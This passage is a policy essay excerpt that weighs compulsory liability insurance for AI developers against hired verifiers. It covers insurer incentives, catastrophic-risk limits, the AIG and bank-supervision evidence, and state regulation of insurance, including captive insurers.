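An essay from the Institute for Law & AI, first published in AI Frontiers, proposes changing the incentives in another way, by requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead of hiring verifiers. An insurer risks its own money when it judges a developer's safeguards. A careless verifier might lose a $5 million contract, while an insurer that promised $1 billion of cover could lose the whole amount. The insurer might still hire a verifier, but it would want an accurate report.

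This would probably work better for fairly frequent accidents than for catastrophes. If a better safeguard cuts the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.2 percentage points, it is worth $2 billion a year to society but only $2 million to an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion. Insurers also have few past claims to learn from, and an insurer that underestimates the danger can offer the lowest premium and win the most customers.

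Insurers can misjudge risk even when their own money is at stake. The insurance group AIG sold protection against losses on mortgage-linked debt and needed a federal rescue in 2008. Evidence from banking is mixed on whether insurers are stricter supervisors. The FDIC, which insures deposits, made 60% of the downgrades at the banks it shared with state examiners, while the Federal Reserve, which doesn't insure them, made 73% at the banks it shared with state examiners.

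Compulsory insurance wouldn't settle the argument over federal or state oversight, because the states are the main regulators of insurance. Agarwal and colleagues note that Congress has considered a federal charter for insurers several times. Without one, state officials would decide whether an AI insurer had enough money to pay its claims.

Insurers could also choose a lenient state. States already compete to host captive insurers, which are subsidiaries that companies set up to insure themselves. A developer could use one to meet an insurance requirement without any outsider putting money at risk, so the law would have to require coverage from an independent insurer.
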